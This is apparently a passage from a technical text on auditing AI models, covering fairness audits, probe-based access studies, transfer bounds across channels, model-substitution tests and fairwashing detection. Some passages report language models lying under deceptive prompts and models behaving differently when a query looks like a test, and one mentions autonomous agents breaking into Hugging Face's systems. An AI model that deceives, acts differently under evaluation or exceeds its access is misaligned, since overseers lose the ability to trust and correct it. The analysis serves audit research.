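Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested whether an auditor can stop sooner by seeing more than the decision. They compared three kinds of output:

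- the decision, yes or no
- the score, a number p between 0 and 1 from which the model makes the decision
- the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the number the model computes just before the score

The models were small neural networks that predicted whether a person earns over $50,000, using either California census data (ACS) or the older Adult census dataset. The tolerated gap between men and women was 5 percentage points. After each query, the auditor finds two pairs of group rates: the pair that best fits the data among those with a gap above 5 points, and the best-fitting pair among those with a gap of at most 5 points. The auditor then takes the logarithm of the ratio of the first pair's likelihood to the second's, rejecting the model if this value reaches 2.77 and accepting the model if the value falls to −1.56. For scores and logits, the same procedure compares group averages. The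 audit ends undecided after 4,000 queries, or earlier if the dataset runs out.

The table shows the average number of queries over 20 runs and the reported verdict. "Robust" refers to a well-trained network and "unstable" to a barely trained one.

| Measure | Dataset and model | True gap in decisions (points) | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | ACS, robust | 9.2 | reject, 2,349 | reject, 2,157 | reject, 708 |
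| Demographic parity | ACS, unstable | 8.9 | reject, 2,412 | reject, 2,406 | reject, 691 |
| Demographic parity | Adult, robust | 17.2 | reject, 191 | reject, 94 | reject, 77 |
| Demographic parity | Adult, unstable | 17.1 | reject, 215 | reject, 114 | reject, 75 |
| Equal opportunity | ACS, robust | 2.0 | accept, 2,711 | accept, 1,060 | undecided, 3,329 |
| Equal opportunity | ACS, unstable | 0.9 | accept, 1,257 | accept, 550 | undecided, 2,829 |
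| Equal opportunity | Adult, robust | 7.5 | undecided, 2,751 | undecided, 2,757 | undecided, 2,512 |
| Equal opportunity | Adult, unstable | 8.2 | undecided, 2,492 | undecided, 3,045 | undecided, 2,717 |

Logits reduced the number of queries by a factor of about three for demographic parity on ACS, but they were worse than decisions for equal opportunity on the same data. On Adult, no kind of output reliably showed whether the equal opportunity gap was too large.

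Individual audits varied widely around these averages. In the first row, a quarter of the decision-only audits were still undecided at the end. The savings also look larger than they are, because Pitsiorlas and colleagues compare their method with a fixed audit of up to 4,000 queries. By the normal approximation, a fixed audit with about 420 queries, split evenly between the sexes, would have at least an 80% chance of detecting that a 17-point gap is above the limit. To choose that number, though, the auditor would have to guess the size of the gap beforehand.

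The stopping thresholds have no proved error rate. They come from Abraham Wald's test for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, with nominal error rates of 5% and 20%. Here each hypothesis covers many possible pairs of rates, and the auditor picks the best-fitting pair after seeing the data, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge this and call the thresholds "operational".

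Their decision-only audits gave only two wrong verdicts in 160 runs, both rejections of the unstable ACS model, whose equal opportunity gap was under 1 point. But none of the models had a gap close to 5 points, where wrong verdicts are most likely. An auditor who needs a guarantee should use a betting test or a confidence sequence instead.

### A gap in scores is not a gap in decisions

The score and logit audits also test a different quantity. Suppose two models each give all men one score and all women another, and forward everyone who scores at least 0.5.

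| Model | Men's score | Women's score | Gap in average scores (points) | Gap in decisions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.49 | 2 | 100 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.55 | 44 | 0 |

An audit that compares average scores with a 5-point tolerance would pass Model A, which forwards every man and no women, and fail Model B, which forwards everyone. More queries don't help, because they only make the estimate of the gap in average scores more precise, when the audit should measure the gap in forwarding rates.

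Logits add a problem of scale. Moving a score from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the logit by 0.20, while moving it from 0.94 to 0.99 changes it by 1.84. So no single logit tolerance corresponds to 5 points in scores, let alone in decisions. Pitsiorlas and colleagues recognise both problems and describe their score and logit audits as proxies. The proxies agreed with the true verdicts on demographic parity for these models, but an auditor can't assume they will for another model.

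The two gaps are the same if the model decides at random with a probability equal to its score. This can happen with a language model, which draws each word from a list of probabilities. If the first word of the recruitment assistant's reply is "forward" or "reject" and settles the decision, the probability of "forward" is the chance that the assistant forwards the application. Averaging these probabilities over applications estimates the selection rate without the noise from the draw. If half of the variance in decisions comes from that draw, the auditor needs half as many applications for the same standard error. The API must report the probabilities at the temperature the assistant uses.

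### Trading access for data and compute

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, looked at richer access more broadly. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three audit tasks, and varied three resources:

- access, from the model's output alone to its hidden layers, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output
- data, the number of queries or labelled examples
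- compute, measured by the number of parameters in the probe

They ran every combination 64 times. For each task they could then see whether more of one resource made up for less of another.

**Estimating a fairness gap.** The audited models were 1,650 small classifiers trained on artificial data. A probe estimated each model's demographic parity gap from 4 to 100 queries and the model's responses. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access to the model reduced it by only 1 to 3. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

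These query counts are far below the budgets in earlier sections. With 100 queries, Hoeffding's margin on a gap is 27 points. A probe can do better only by using patterns learned from the 1,155 training models, whose gaps were known. Its accuracy on a commercial model would depend on how closely that model resembles them.

In the task of detecting manipulated answers, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to distinguish these responses from honest ones. Goyal and colleagues measured its success by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no prediction, the AUC stayed at about 0.5 however much data or compute the probe had. Averaged over the other resources, the logit added 0.08 to the AUC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per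 model made little difference.

The value of access depends on how the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the substitute input had the opposite prediction but similar confidence. When Goyal and colleagues instead used the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the logit alone allowed near-perfect detection, because such inputs lie close to the decision boundary and have unusually small logits.

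The third task was to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Given a question and a reply, the probe classified whether the model was lying. In the training data, lies came from system prompts telling the model to deceive the user. The table gives the largest probe's AUC, averaged over the four models.

| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
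|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Deeper layers added little, and with 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the average AUC by at most 0.035. For Mistral's model, however, deeper layers kept helping, and more data could make up for missing layers.

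The high scores may partly reflect how the lies were produced. The probe was not given the system prompt, but the model was, so the model's hidden layers could contain traces of the instruction to lie. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on types of lie that were not in the training data. In one test, where the models chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from users who stated a harmful purpose, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 slightly reduced the average AUC on new types of lie whenever the probe used hidden layers, probably because the probe fit the particular lies in its training data more closely.

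None of these results is a bound on how many queries an audit needs. Goyal and colleagues note that a better method might do more with the same resources, so their results show only a lower limit on what is achievable in these settings. Their contour plots are somewhat optimistic even about that limit because, like the best of the twenty configurations, they show the best of several results, in this case 64 runs on the test data. The lie-detection averages in the table don't have this problem, but they cover only four models and one way of making them lie, and an auditor can't attach a failure probability δ to them.

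## Carrying a guarantee from one access channel to another

The recruitment assistant's estimated violation rate of 8% came from the audit API, but job-seekers use the public web page. Hoeffding's inequality can be applied to either channel, but it bounds the rate only for the channel the auditor queried. Another 10,000 API queries would narrow the interval for the API's rate without providing any information about the web page's rate.

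If the auditor can query the page freely, they should repeat the audit there. Often they can't, for example because the page limits how many résumés one visitor can upload. They then need to know how far apart the two rates could be.

### Why honest channels differ

A company may make the channels differ on purpose, but the same application can also get different responses for ordinary technical reasons:

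- The page may add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which a rogue employee or a bad update changed the system prompt of the chatbot Grok on the social network X. An auditor who queried the model without that prompt would have missed them.
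- A filter on one channel may block or rewrite some responses.
- The channels may run different versions of the model. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.
- One channel may run a quantised model, whose internal numbers the company has rounded to save memory and money.
- The sampling settings may differ. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, mentions a developer whose own service penalises words that have already appeared in a response.
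- One channel may have a fault. According to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure bugs in 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

The channels may also have different users. If the page receives a larger share of applications from people over sixty than the auditor's sample contains, its violation rate can be higher even if both channels respond identically to every application.

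A model may also behave differently when a query looks like a test. If the API's system prompt mentions an audit, the auditor can detect the effect by sending the same applications to both channels. But the clue may be in the application itself, such as an invented employer or one career history under thirty names. Both channels would then give the same misleading result. Suppose the assistant breaks the rule on 10% of ordinary applications and 2% of those that look like tests. If half of the auditor's applications look like tests, the auditor will measure a 6% rate on both channels, while the rate for real applicants is 10%. The auditor can reduce this risk by drawing real applications from the log and changing them as little as possible.

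### Bounding the difference by disagreement

Suppose for now that each channel always gives the same response to the same application. Write ℓ_A(X) for the loss on the API and ℓ_B(X) for the loss on the page. Then

|R_B − R_A| = |E[ℓ_B(X) − ℓ_A(X)]| ≤ E|ℓ_B(X) − ℓ_A(X)| = d.

When each loss is 0 or 1, d is the disagreement rate, the share of applications for which exactly one channel's response breaks the rule. If the API's true violation rate is 8% and the channels disagree on 3% of applications, the page's true violation rate is between 5% and 11%.

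The two channels' violation rates often differ by less than their disagreement rate, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the API breaks the rule on 8% of applications. If only the page breaks it on 2%, and only the API does on 1%, the page's rate is 9%. A regulator who only wants to avoid passing a bad model needs to bound only the disagreements where the page breaks the rule and the API doesn't.

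Measuring disagreement can require fewer judgments than measuring a violation rate, because when the two responses are identical, their losses are the same and nobody has to judge them.

Each group's selection rate can differ between channels by at most that group's disagreement rate, so the fairness gap can differ by at most the sum of the two disagreement rates, d₁ + d₂. If the API forwards 40% of men and 32% of women, and the channels disagree on 3% of each group, the gap on the page is between 2 and 14 points.

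As with an imperfect copy of a model, a low overall disagreement rate between two channels gives much less assurance about a gap between groups than about an overall rate. If the channels disagree on 1% of all applications, and all of those come from the tenth of applicants who are over sixty, the gap between older and younger applicants could change by 10 points. A fairness auditor should therefore measure disagreement separately in each group.

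### When the population changes too

If the page also has a different mix of applicants, the bound needs another term. Let P be the distribution of applications in the audit and Q the distribution on the page. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible applications. It equals the total extra probability that Q gives to the applications that are more common under Q than under P. The violation rate rises most if all the violations fall on those applications, and even then it rises by no more than TV(P, Q). Adding the two steps, from the API to the page and from P to Q, gives

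|R_B on Q − R_A on P| ≤ d + TV(P, Q),

with d measured on applications drawn from P. A fairness gap needs a total variation term for each group as well as a disagreement term.

This bound can be very loose. Suppose 10% of applicants in the audit are over sixty, compared with 20% on the page, and applications within each age group have the same distribution in both. The total variation distance is 0.1, so the bound allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. With the rates used earlier, 20% for applicants over sixty and 5% for everyone else, the overall rate rises only from 6.5% to 8%.

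The auditor usually can't estimate the total variation distance between two collections of free text, because almost every résumé is unique and even two samples from the same population would share hardly any. Drawing applications from the page's own log is better, as is reweighting the sample using features such as age. Alternatively, Ajarra and Basu suggest treating the change in a model's error rate between two populations as a property to audit. The auditor can estimate that change from a sample of each population without knowing the distance between them.

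### Splitting the failure probability

An auditor who carries a result from the API to the page relies on two estimates, the API's violation rate and the disagreement rate. Either could be wrong. By the union bound, if each fails with probability at most δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|R̂_A − R_B| ≤ ε_A + d̄,

where ε_A is the margin of error for the API and d̄ is an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate. If the population also changes, the auditor adds the total variation term.

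To find d̄, the auditor sends the same randomly drawn applications to both channels. This is a count of rare events, so the methods for rare failures apply. If 300 pairs produce no disagreement, the disagreement rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

with 95% confidence, so the two violation rates differ by at most one point. One disagreement in 300 would raise the bound to 1.6 points.

The combined guarantee splits δ equally between the two estimates. The bound on the disagreement rate, from 300 pairs without a disagreement, becomes 1.2 percentage points, and Hoeffding's margin for 750 API queries becomes 5.4 points. The 8% estimate is therefore within 6.6 points of the page's rate. The 300 applications can come from the original 750, so the auditor makes only 300 new queries, all to the page.

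The assistant's pass on the API doesn't carry over to the page. Its upper bound on the API was 9.8%, below the 10% limit. With δ split evenly between the two bounds, the Clopper–Pearson bound for the API rises to 10.2%, and adding the disagreement bound gives 11.4% for the page. A different split wouldn't help much, because the original bound was only 0.2 points below the limit. Ruling out a disagreement rate above 0.2% takes at least 1,500 pairs without a disagreement, so a fresh audit of the page with 750 queries would be easier.

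Transferring a guarantee makes more sense when API queries are plentiful and the auditor needs high accuracy. Estimating the page's rate directly to within 2 points requires 4,612 page queries under Hoeffding's inequality. The auditor could instead estimate the API's rate to within 1 point with 21,911 queries, then use 368 pairs without a disagreement to show that the page's rate differs from the API's by at most another point. This cuts page queries by more than 90%, provided the channels agree that closely.

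### Estimating the difference from pairs

If some pairs disagree, the auditor can estimate the difference between the channels instead of just bounding it. For each application, the auditor subtracts the API's loss from the page's, which gives −1, 0 or 1. The average of these differences is an estimate of R_B − R_A.

The variance of this difference is at most the disagreement rate, because its square is 1 when the channels disagree and 0 otherwise. No value can be more than 2 away from the average, so Bernstein's inequality gives

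n = ln(2/δ) × (2d + 4ε/3) / ε².

If the auditor knows that disagreement is at most 2%, then 615 pairs are enough to estimate the difference to within 0.02 with δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality would require 4,612 fresh queries to estimate the page's rate to the same accuracy.

This example overstates the benefit of the paired method. An auditor who already knows that disagreement is at most 2% can conclude, without sending any pairs, that the rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. Pairs are useful when the auditor needs more accuracy than that or when disagreement is more common. Hoeffding's budget is also a weak baseline, since Bernstein's inequality works for fresh queries too. The table assumes δ = 0.05, and its last column also assumes a violation rate of 10% on the page.

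| Disagreement at most | Accuracy (points) | Pairs | Fresh page queries, Hoeffding | Fresh page queries, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1,968 | 18,445 | 6,862 |
| 5% | 2 | 1,169 | 4,612 | 1,771 |
| 10% | 2 | 2,091 | 4,612 | 1,771 |

Pairs need fewer queries to the page when the disagreement rate is clearly below the variance of a single loss (9% here). Even then, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the pairs estimate only the difference. To get the page's rate, the auditor adds that difference to the API's estimate, so the result also includes the API estimate's error. If the API's margin of error is 5.4 points, measuring the difference to within 1 point achieves little.

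### When responses are random

Everything above assumes that a channel always gives the same response to the same application. A language model usually draws its words at random, which makes the disagreement rate misleading.

Suppose both channels serve exactly the same assistant with the same settings, and it breaks the rule with a probability of 10% on every application. The chance that exactly one of two independent responses breaks the rule is

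2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

The transfer bound would therefore allow a difference of 18 points between identical channels. Using more pairs would estimate the 18% more precisely but not reduce it. If some applications are riskier than others, the figure falls to 2R(1 − R)(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between responses to the same application. With ρ = 0.5, it would be 9%.

Setting the temperature to zero isn't a reliable solution because it changes the behaviour being measured, and responses can still vary. Chauvin and colleagues tested 131 commercial endpoints, each one provider's service for one model, with up to 2,000 very short prompts per endpoint. On 78% of the endpoints, at least one prompt produced different first words when they sent it three times. They attribute this to rounding, which can leave two words exactly tied, and to small variations in how servers process requests.

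The auditor should compare violation rates instead of individual responses. As when comparing two groups, estimating the difference to within 5 points takes 1,476 queries per channel by Hoeffding's inequality. A direct audit of the page needs 738, so the comparison is worth making only if the difference itself matters. Sending the same applications to both channels still helps a little. If ρ is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. If every application carries the same risk, pairing has no effect.

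Two channels can also have the same overall rate but treat particular applications differently. To check for this, the auditor can send each application twice to each channel. In each round they subtract the API's loss from the page's, and then they multiply the two differences. The average of these products estimates

E[(p_B(X) − p_A(X))²],

where p_A(X) and p_B(X) are the probabilities of a violation on application X. For identical channels this is zero, even though 18% of the pairs disagree. If the page is 20 points worse for half of the applications and 20 points better for the other half, the overall rates match but the average is 0.04. Its square root, 0.2, is also an upper limit on the difference between the overall rates.

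### Testing whether two channels serve the same model

Another approach is to test whether both channels serve the same model. If their responses have exactly the same distribution, every violation rate and fairness gap on a given population is the same too. Researchers have developed several such tests, mostly for customers who suspect that a provider has substituted a cheaper model.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare a sample of responses from each channel. They count the positions at which two responses to the same prompt match, and conclude that the distributions differ if responses from one channel match each other noticeably more than they match responses from the other.

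If the auditor has the model's weights, they can run a trusted copy and use fewer API responses. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) rank each API response among 100 responses from the copy by how well the copy predicts the words in each. If the API serves the same model, every rank is equally likely.

*API-TAIL* also uses a copy, but its test allows for differences in settings. The test first fits the copy's temperature to the whole batch of responses, then counts the responses that are still very unlikely under the copy. It sets the alarm threshold by running the copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

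B3IT, a method from Chauvin and colleagues, tests for changes in a model over time. It uses prompts for which two or more first words are tied at temperature zero, because a tiny change to the model can break the tie. With a two-way tie, three new samples all begin with the same word a quarter of the time by chance, so the method averages over five prompts.

The table gives the size and performance of each test. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference.

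| Test | What else the auditor needs | API responses per test | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | a sample from the other channel | 250 | median power of 77% against quantised or watermarked models |
| Zhu and colleagues | the model's weights | 100 | average power of 39–64% against 4-bit models and 5–13% against 8-bit models |
| *API-TAIL* | the model's weights | 200 | power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases where another model answered 10% of requests |
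| Chauvin and colleagues | 50 earlier samples per prompt | 15 | AUC of 0.90 for a range of small changes |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues, for example, average over cases in which the altered model answers anywhere from none to all of the requests. Their test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so an average power of 5% means it can't detect the change. Its average power was much higher, at 86% to 90%, against hidden system prompts designed to disable a model's safeguards.

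The tests have found real differences. Gao and colleagues checked 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 didn't match the weights Meta released. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, including the Mistral replacement, which Together AI had announced in its public changelog.

A test can raise an alarm even when the two channels have the same violation rate. When Zhu and colleagues applied a version of Gao and colleagues' test to a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, it raised an alarm every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each response. After they restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%. In Gao and colleagues' own coding test, the distance between two channels' responses explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

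Harmless settings are a bigger problem. *API-TAIL* recalibrated the two older tests so that they would rarely raise a false alarm under any of its legitimate configurations. Both then had zero power to detect a different model answering 10% of requests. The paper used adapted versions of these tests and was promoting a rival method, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to them, but the difficulty seems real. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the same problem with benchmark scores, where a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can blame it for a low score.

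Passing Gao and colleagues' test is also weak evidence that a channel serves the model it claims to. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, warns that a pass doesn't certify faithful serving because the test covers only the sampled responses. In one of *API-TAIL*'s experiments, an older version of the same model answered 10% of requests, and the test detected this 33% of the time with 200 short responses and 62% with 400. In another, with longer responses and a different supplier of the older model, the test never detected the substitution, even with 400 responses. Sending a share s of requests to another model can change a channel's violation rate by up to s, so a channel could pass the test and still have a violation rate 10 percentage points higher.

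How close two channels are depends on the measure. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) measures both the difference in responses within one period and the drift between runs, and finds that the two measures can rank the same services differently.

For an auditor who wants a violation rate, these tests are most useful as inexpensive checks between audits. If a test detects a change, the auditor would measure the violation rate again. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) detects changes as small as one step of further training from the probabilities of a single output token, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Gao and colleagues note that their test can also compare just one feature of the responses, such as whether an answer is correct. This is an advantage for a compliance audit because the auditor can use the loss as the feature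 and ignore differences such as a missing space, though Gao and colleagues regard missing other differences as a weakness.

### TikTok's research API

TikTok is a well-documented example of a platform whose access channels differ. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data, which TikTok does mainly through a research API. Ordinary users see the same videos in the app or on the website.

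*Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* (Darius, 2024) describes collecting posts by about 400 political parties around the 2024 European elections. The API reported far fewer views and shares than the app and website did. Its like counts were nearly right, but its comment counts also included saves of the video. Darius and colleagues noticed the problem only because some figures looked odd, and confirmed it by scraping the website. Collecting more videos through the API would have reproduced the error.

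Darius's account of this case describes a data fault, possibly an outdated or incorrect database, which TikTok had repaired by July 2024 after the researchers reported it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite the case as evidence that companies may manipulate an audit API, but the account shows only that two channels can differ badly, not that anyone intended it. TikTok explains in its developer documentation that video queries use archived data, that new videos take up to 48 hours to appear, and that statistics can take up to ten days to update. These delays could explain small discrepancies in recent videos, though probably not the extreme ones that Darius found.

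Later studies found that many videos were missing altogether. In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) started with about 260,000 videos from donated viewing histories. Roughly one in eight was publicly visible but unavailable through the API. The missing videos included advertisements, some of TikTok's own announcements and everything by creators registered in Canada. The researchers found no explanation for many others. Some of the initial losses occurred because they requested videos in batches of 100, and a deleted video could make public videos in the same batch disappear from the results.

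A missing share m limits what a rate measured through the API can reveal about what users see:

users' rate = (1 − m) × API's rate + m × rate among missing videos.

The violation rate among videos missing from the API could be anything from 0 to 100%. If 8% of the videos on the API break a rule and one in eight of the videos users can see is missing from it, the rate for users is between 7% and 19.5%. No number of API queries can narrow that range. For a rule about advertisements, the API would be almost useless.

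For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recorded every post that TikTok recommended to a test account before the 2025 German election. They could later retrieve about 75% of these posts through the API. Not all of the missing 25% were due to the API, because 23% of the posts had already gone offline or become private by early March. Those losses would still bias an audit of what users saw, because at the last check only 54% of political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. If political posts had made up a fifth of the original feed, an auditor who collected the posts at that point would have estimated their share at about 14%.

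The posts they could retrieve also came with less information. In a 2023 comparison that Bekavac and Mayer cite, the API returned 32 data fields, while TikTok's website returned 186. The missing fields appear to include internal labels such as content warnings, so an auditor couldn't use the API to check whether TikTok had labelled harmful posts. The European Commission has preliminarily found both TikTok and Meta in breach of their duty to provide researchers with data.

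The size of such a gap can also change quickly. Meta's research tool originally gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. That threshold would have excluded 49% of the posts that Instagram recommended to Bekavac and Mayer's other test account. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The newest threshold would exclude only 2.5% of the same feed.

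## When the audited company controls the access channel

The channel differences in the last section could all have honest causes, but the recruitment company could also create one deliberately. It runs the audit API, knows that the queries come from an auditor, and wants to pass. If it returns decisions through the API that look fairer than those users receive on the public web page, researchers call this fairwashing.

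Sometimes an outside investigator can't query the relevant model at all. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

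### Why more queries to one channel don't help

Suppose two companies have audit APIs that both forward 50% of men and 40% of women, a selection-rate ratio of 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule. The first company's web page makes the same decisions as its API. The second company's page forwards 50% of men and only 12% of women, a ratio of 0.24. An auditor who sees only the APIs gets answers with the same distribution from both, so any rule based on those answers will flag the first company as often as the second. In the earlier proof that the query budget must grow as 1/ε², each query gave a little evidence, measured by the kl distance. Here that distance is zero, so no number of API queries can distinguish the two companies.

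Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove this in a lemma that covers any API answers meeting the fairness limit. Probes on logits and hidden layers have detected some substituted answers, but these richer outputs are not a general solution because the company supplies them too. The auditor needs information from outside the API, either through another channel or from independent knowledge of the right answers.

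### Adding a second source

In their Two-Source Audit Model, the audit has six steps:

1. The company opens an audit API.
2. The auditor sends it queries.
3. The company answers, either with the decisions its users would get or with different ones.
4. The auditor records the answers and estimates the selection-rate ratio.
5. The auditor collects observations from a second source that the company has not adapted for the audit, such as the public web page. They match each observation to an API query and count the mismatches.
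6. The auditor gives two verdicts. The company is unfair if the ratio is below 0.8, and manipulative if there are too many mismatches.

If the matching were perfect, a single mismatch would prove that the channels differ, but not that the company manipulated one intentionally. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues put TikTok's API in this category and say that any discrepancy would signal intentional manipulation. But according to Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, TikTok's documentation limits the API to videos by adult creators, so an auditor following this rule would wrongly accuse TikTok after finding a 17-year-old's video on the website. With a language model, even unmanipulated channels can disagree by chance, and no single response can reveal that a substitute model produced it, as *API-TAIL* notes.

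In the recruitment case, the matching relies on guessing gender from first names, which is wrong 5.8% of the time. If the company is honest and these errors are independent, the number of mismatches follows a binomial distribution. In 127 checks, the auditor expects about 7.4 mismatches, and the chance of 13 or more is 3.3%. An auditor who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% should therefore accuse the company only if there are at least 13 mismatches. The threshold in the paper is 12, which an honest company reaches 6.6% of the time.

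### How many answers have to differ

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on a simulated company whose model predicts whether people earn over $50,000. The users' version selects women at 0.24 times the rate for men. Let γ be the share of women rejected by the users' version whom the API accepts. If the users' version accepts a share w of women, the API accepts w + γ(1 − w). Dividing by the men's rate, Y, gives

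API ratio = μ(1 − γ) + γ/Y,

where μ is the ratio users experience. To reach a limit τ, the company needs

γ = (τ − μ) / (1/Y − μ).

The reported results imply that Y is about one half. With μ = 0.24 and τ = 0.8, γ is then 0.56 / 1.76, or about 32%. The API accepts 40% of women, and the users' version accepts 12%.

The paper also reports 32%, but its Theorem 1 doesn't produce that number. The theorem divides the margin of error by τ − 1/Y. Y can't exceed 1, so 1/Y is at least 1, and with the limit τ set to 0.8 the result is always negative. The proof replaces the company's true ratio with the limit, but a company exactly at the limit doesn't need to change anything.

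This also undermines Theorem 3, which uses the same quantity to calculate how many checks are enough to catch any company that passes by changing its answers. No fixed number of checks can do that when matching is imperfect, because a company with a true ratio of 0.79 would need to change its answers for less than 1% of rejected women, and the matching errors would hide a difference that small.

### Recomputing the detection rate

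The paper reports that 127 checks detect the 32% manipulation 70% of the time. Its own formula gives a much higher figure. If the company changes a share γ of the answers checked, and matching errors occur at rate q, the mismatch rate is

γ(1 − q) + (1 − γ)q.

With γ = 0.32 and q = 0.058, the expected mismatch rate is 34%, or about 43 mismatches in 127 checks. The chance of seeing 12 or fewer is below one in a billion, so detection should be practically certain.

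Most of the discrepancy probably comes from what γ measures. It is a share of rejected women, but the formula treats it as a share of everyone checked. If a third of the people checked are women, and the users' version rejects 88% of them, the company has changed only

1/3 × 0.88 × 0.32 = 9%

of the answers. The mismatch rate is then 14%, and 127 checks detect the manipulation about 92% of the time.

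For the detection rate to fall to 70%, either the company must have changed only about 6% of the answers, or the matching error rate must have been about 2.5%, lower than the rate used to set the threshold. One description of the simulated matching method supports the second explanation. The method knows the gender of 94.2% of people and guesses at random for the rest, so it is wrong for only 2.9%, which would give a detection rate of about 74%. In further simulations, the reported rate ranged from 37% to 80%, depending on which answers differed.

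### Choosing which answers to check

The auditor can do much better than checking answers at random by checking only the women the API accepted and the men it rejected. The API can raise the ratio of women's selection rate to men's only by accepting a woman whom the page rejects or rejecting a man whom the page accepts.

In the simulated case, the users' version would reject 28 of every 40 women the API accepts. Checking five of the women the API accepts would be enough. If the auditor accuses the company when there are two or more mismatches, the false-alarm rate is 3% and the detection rate is 96%.

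Checking only women the API accepted also gives the auditor a large advantage when the violation is smaller. Suppose the page accepts 35% of women and 50% of men, and the API accepts 40% of women. The auditor would detect this about 13% of the time with 127 random checks, and about 99% of the time if all 127 checks were of women the API accepted.

These figures assume the 5.8% error rate also holds for the selected applications, which the auditor would have to verify. The second source must also let the auditor look up particular applications, for example by submitting the same résumé to the page. Since the company could have changed the answers for men instead, the auditor would split the checks between the two kinds of application.

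### Splitting the budget

Each query used for checking leaves one fewer for estimating the ratio. The table divides 750 queries between checking and estimating, using random checks and the simulated company. The margin is based on the normal approximation, with the estimating queries split evenly between men and women.

| Checks | Queries left for estimating | 95% margin on the API's ratio | Chance of detection |
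|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 0.13 | none |
| 50 | 700 | 0.13 | 57% |
| 127 | 623 | 0.14 | 92% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.16 | over 99% |
| 675 | 75 | 0.40 | practically certain |

A modest number of checks reduces precision very little. If the auditor uses nearly all its queries on checks, it will be sure that the company manipulated its answers but will have little idea of the API's ratio.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues highlight a split of the query budget that makes detection certain, with a margin of 57 percentage points. They describe this split both as 90% of the budget and as around 340 checks, but 90% of the 750-query budget is 675. Whichever figure is correct, a 57-point margin is far too wide for judging compliance with the four-fifths rule.

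### Who measures the matching error

The company must not supply the matching error rate, because the auditor uses it to decide how many mismatches are suspicious. Suppose the true error rate is 5.8% and changed answers raise the mismatch rate to 14%. If the auditor believes the company's claim that the error rate is 14%, the threshold rises from 12 mismatches to about 24, and the auditor accuses the company no more than 5% of the time. Extra checks don't help, because the threshold rises along with the expected number of mismatches. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove this in general and compare it to the rule that financial auditors must be independent.

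The paper recommends estimating the error rate from outside sources such as censuses, but an outside figure can also be wrong for the applicants being audited. TheNAMES in the experiment were the ten most popular for girls and the ten most popular for boys in France in 2024. The matching rule treats names ending in a, e or i as female. It assigns Romy and Noah at random and classifies the other eighteen correctly. Adult job-seekers have different names, and the rule would classify men named Pierre or Philippe as women.

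If the real error rate were 8% instead of 5.8%, an honest company would fail the 127-check test 22% of the time. The auditor should measure the error rate on résumés from similar applicants whose gender is known, then set the threshold using the upper end of its confidence interval. Random variation in a language model's decisions adds mismatches, so the auditor has to measure that variation too.

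### Checking against known answers

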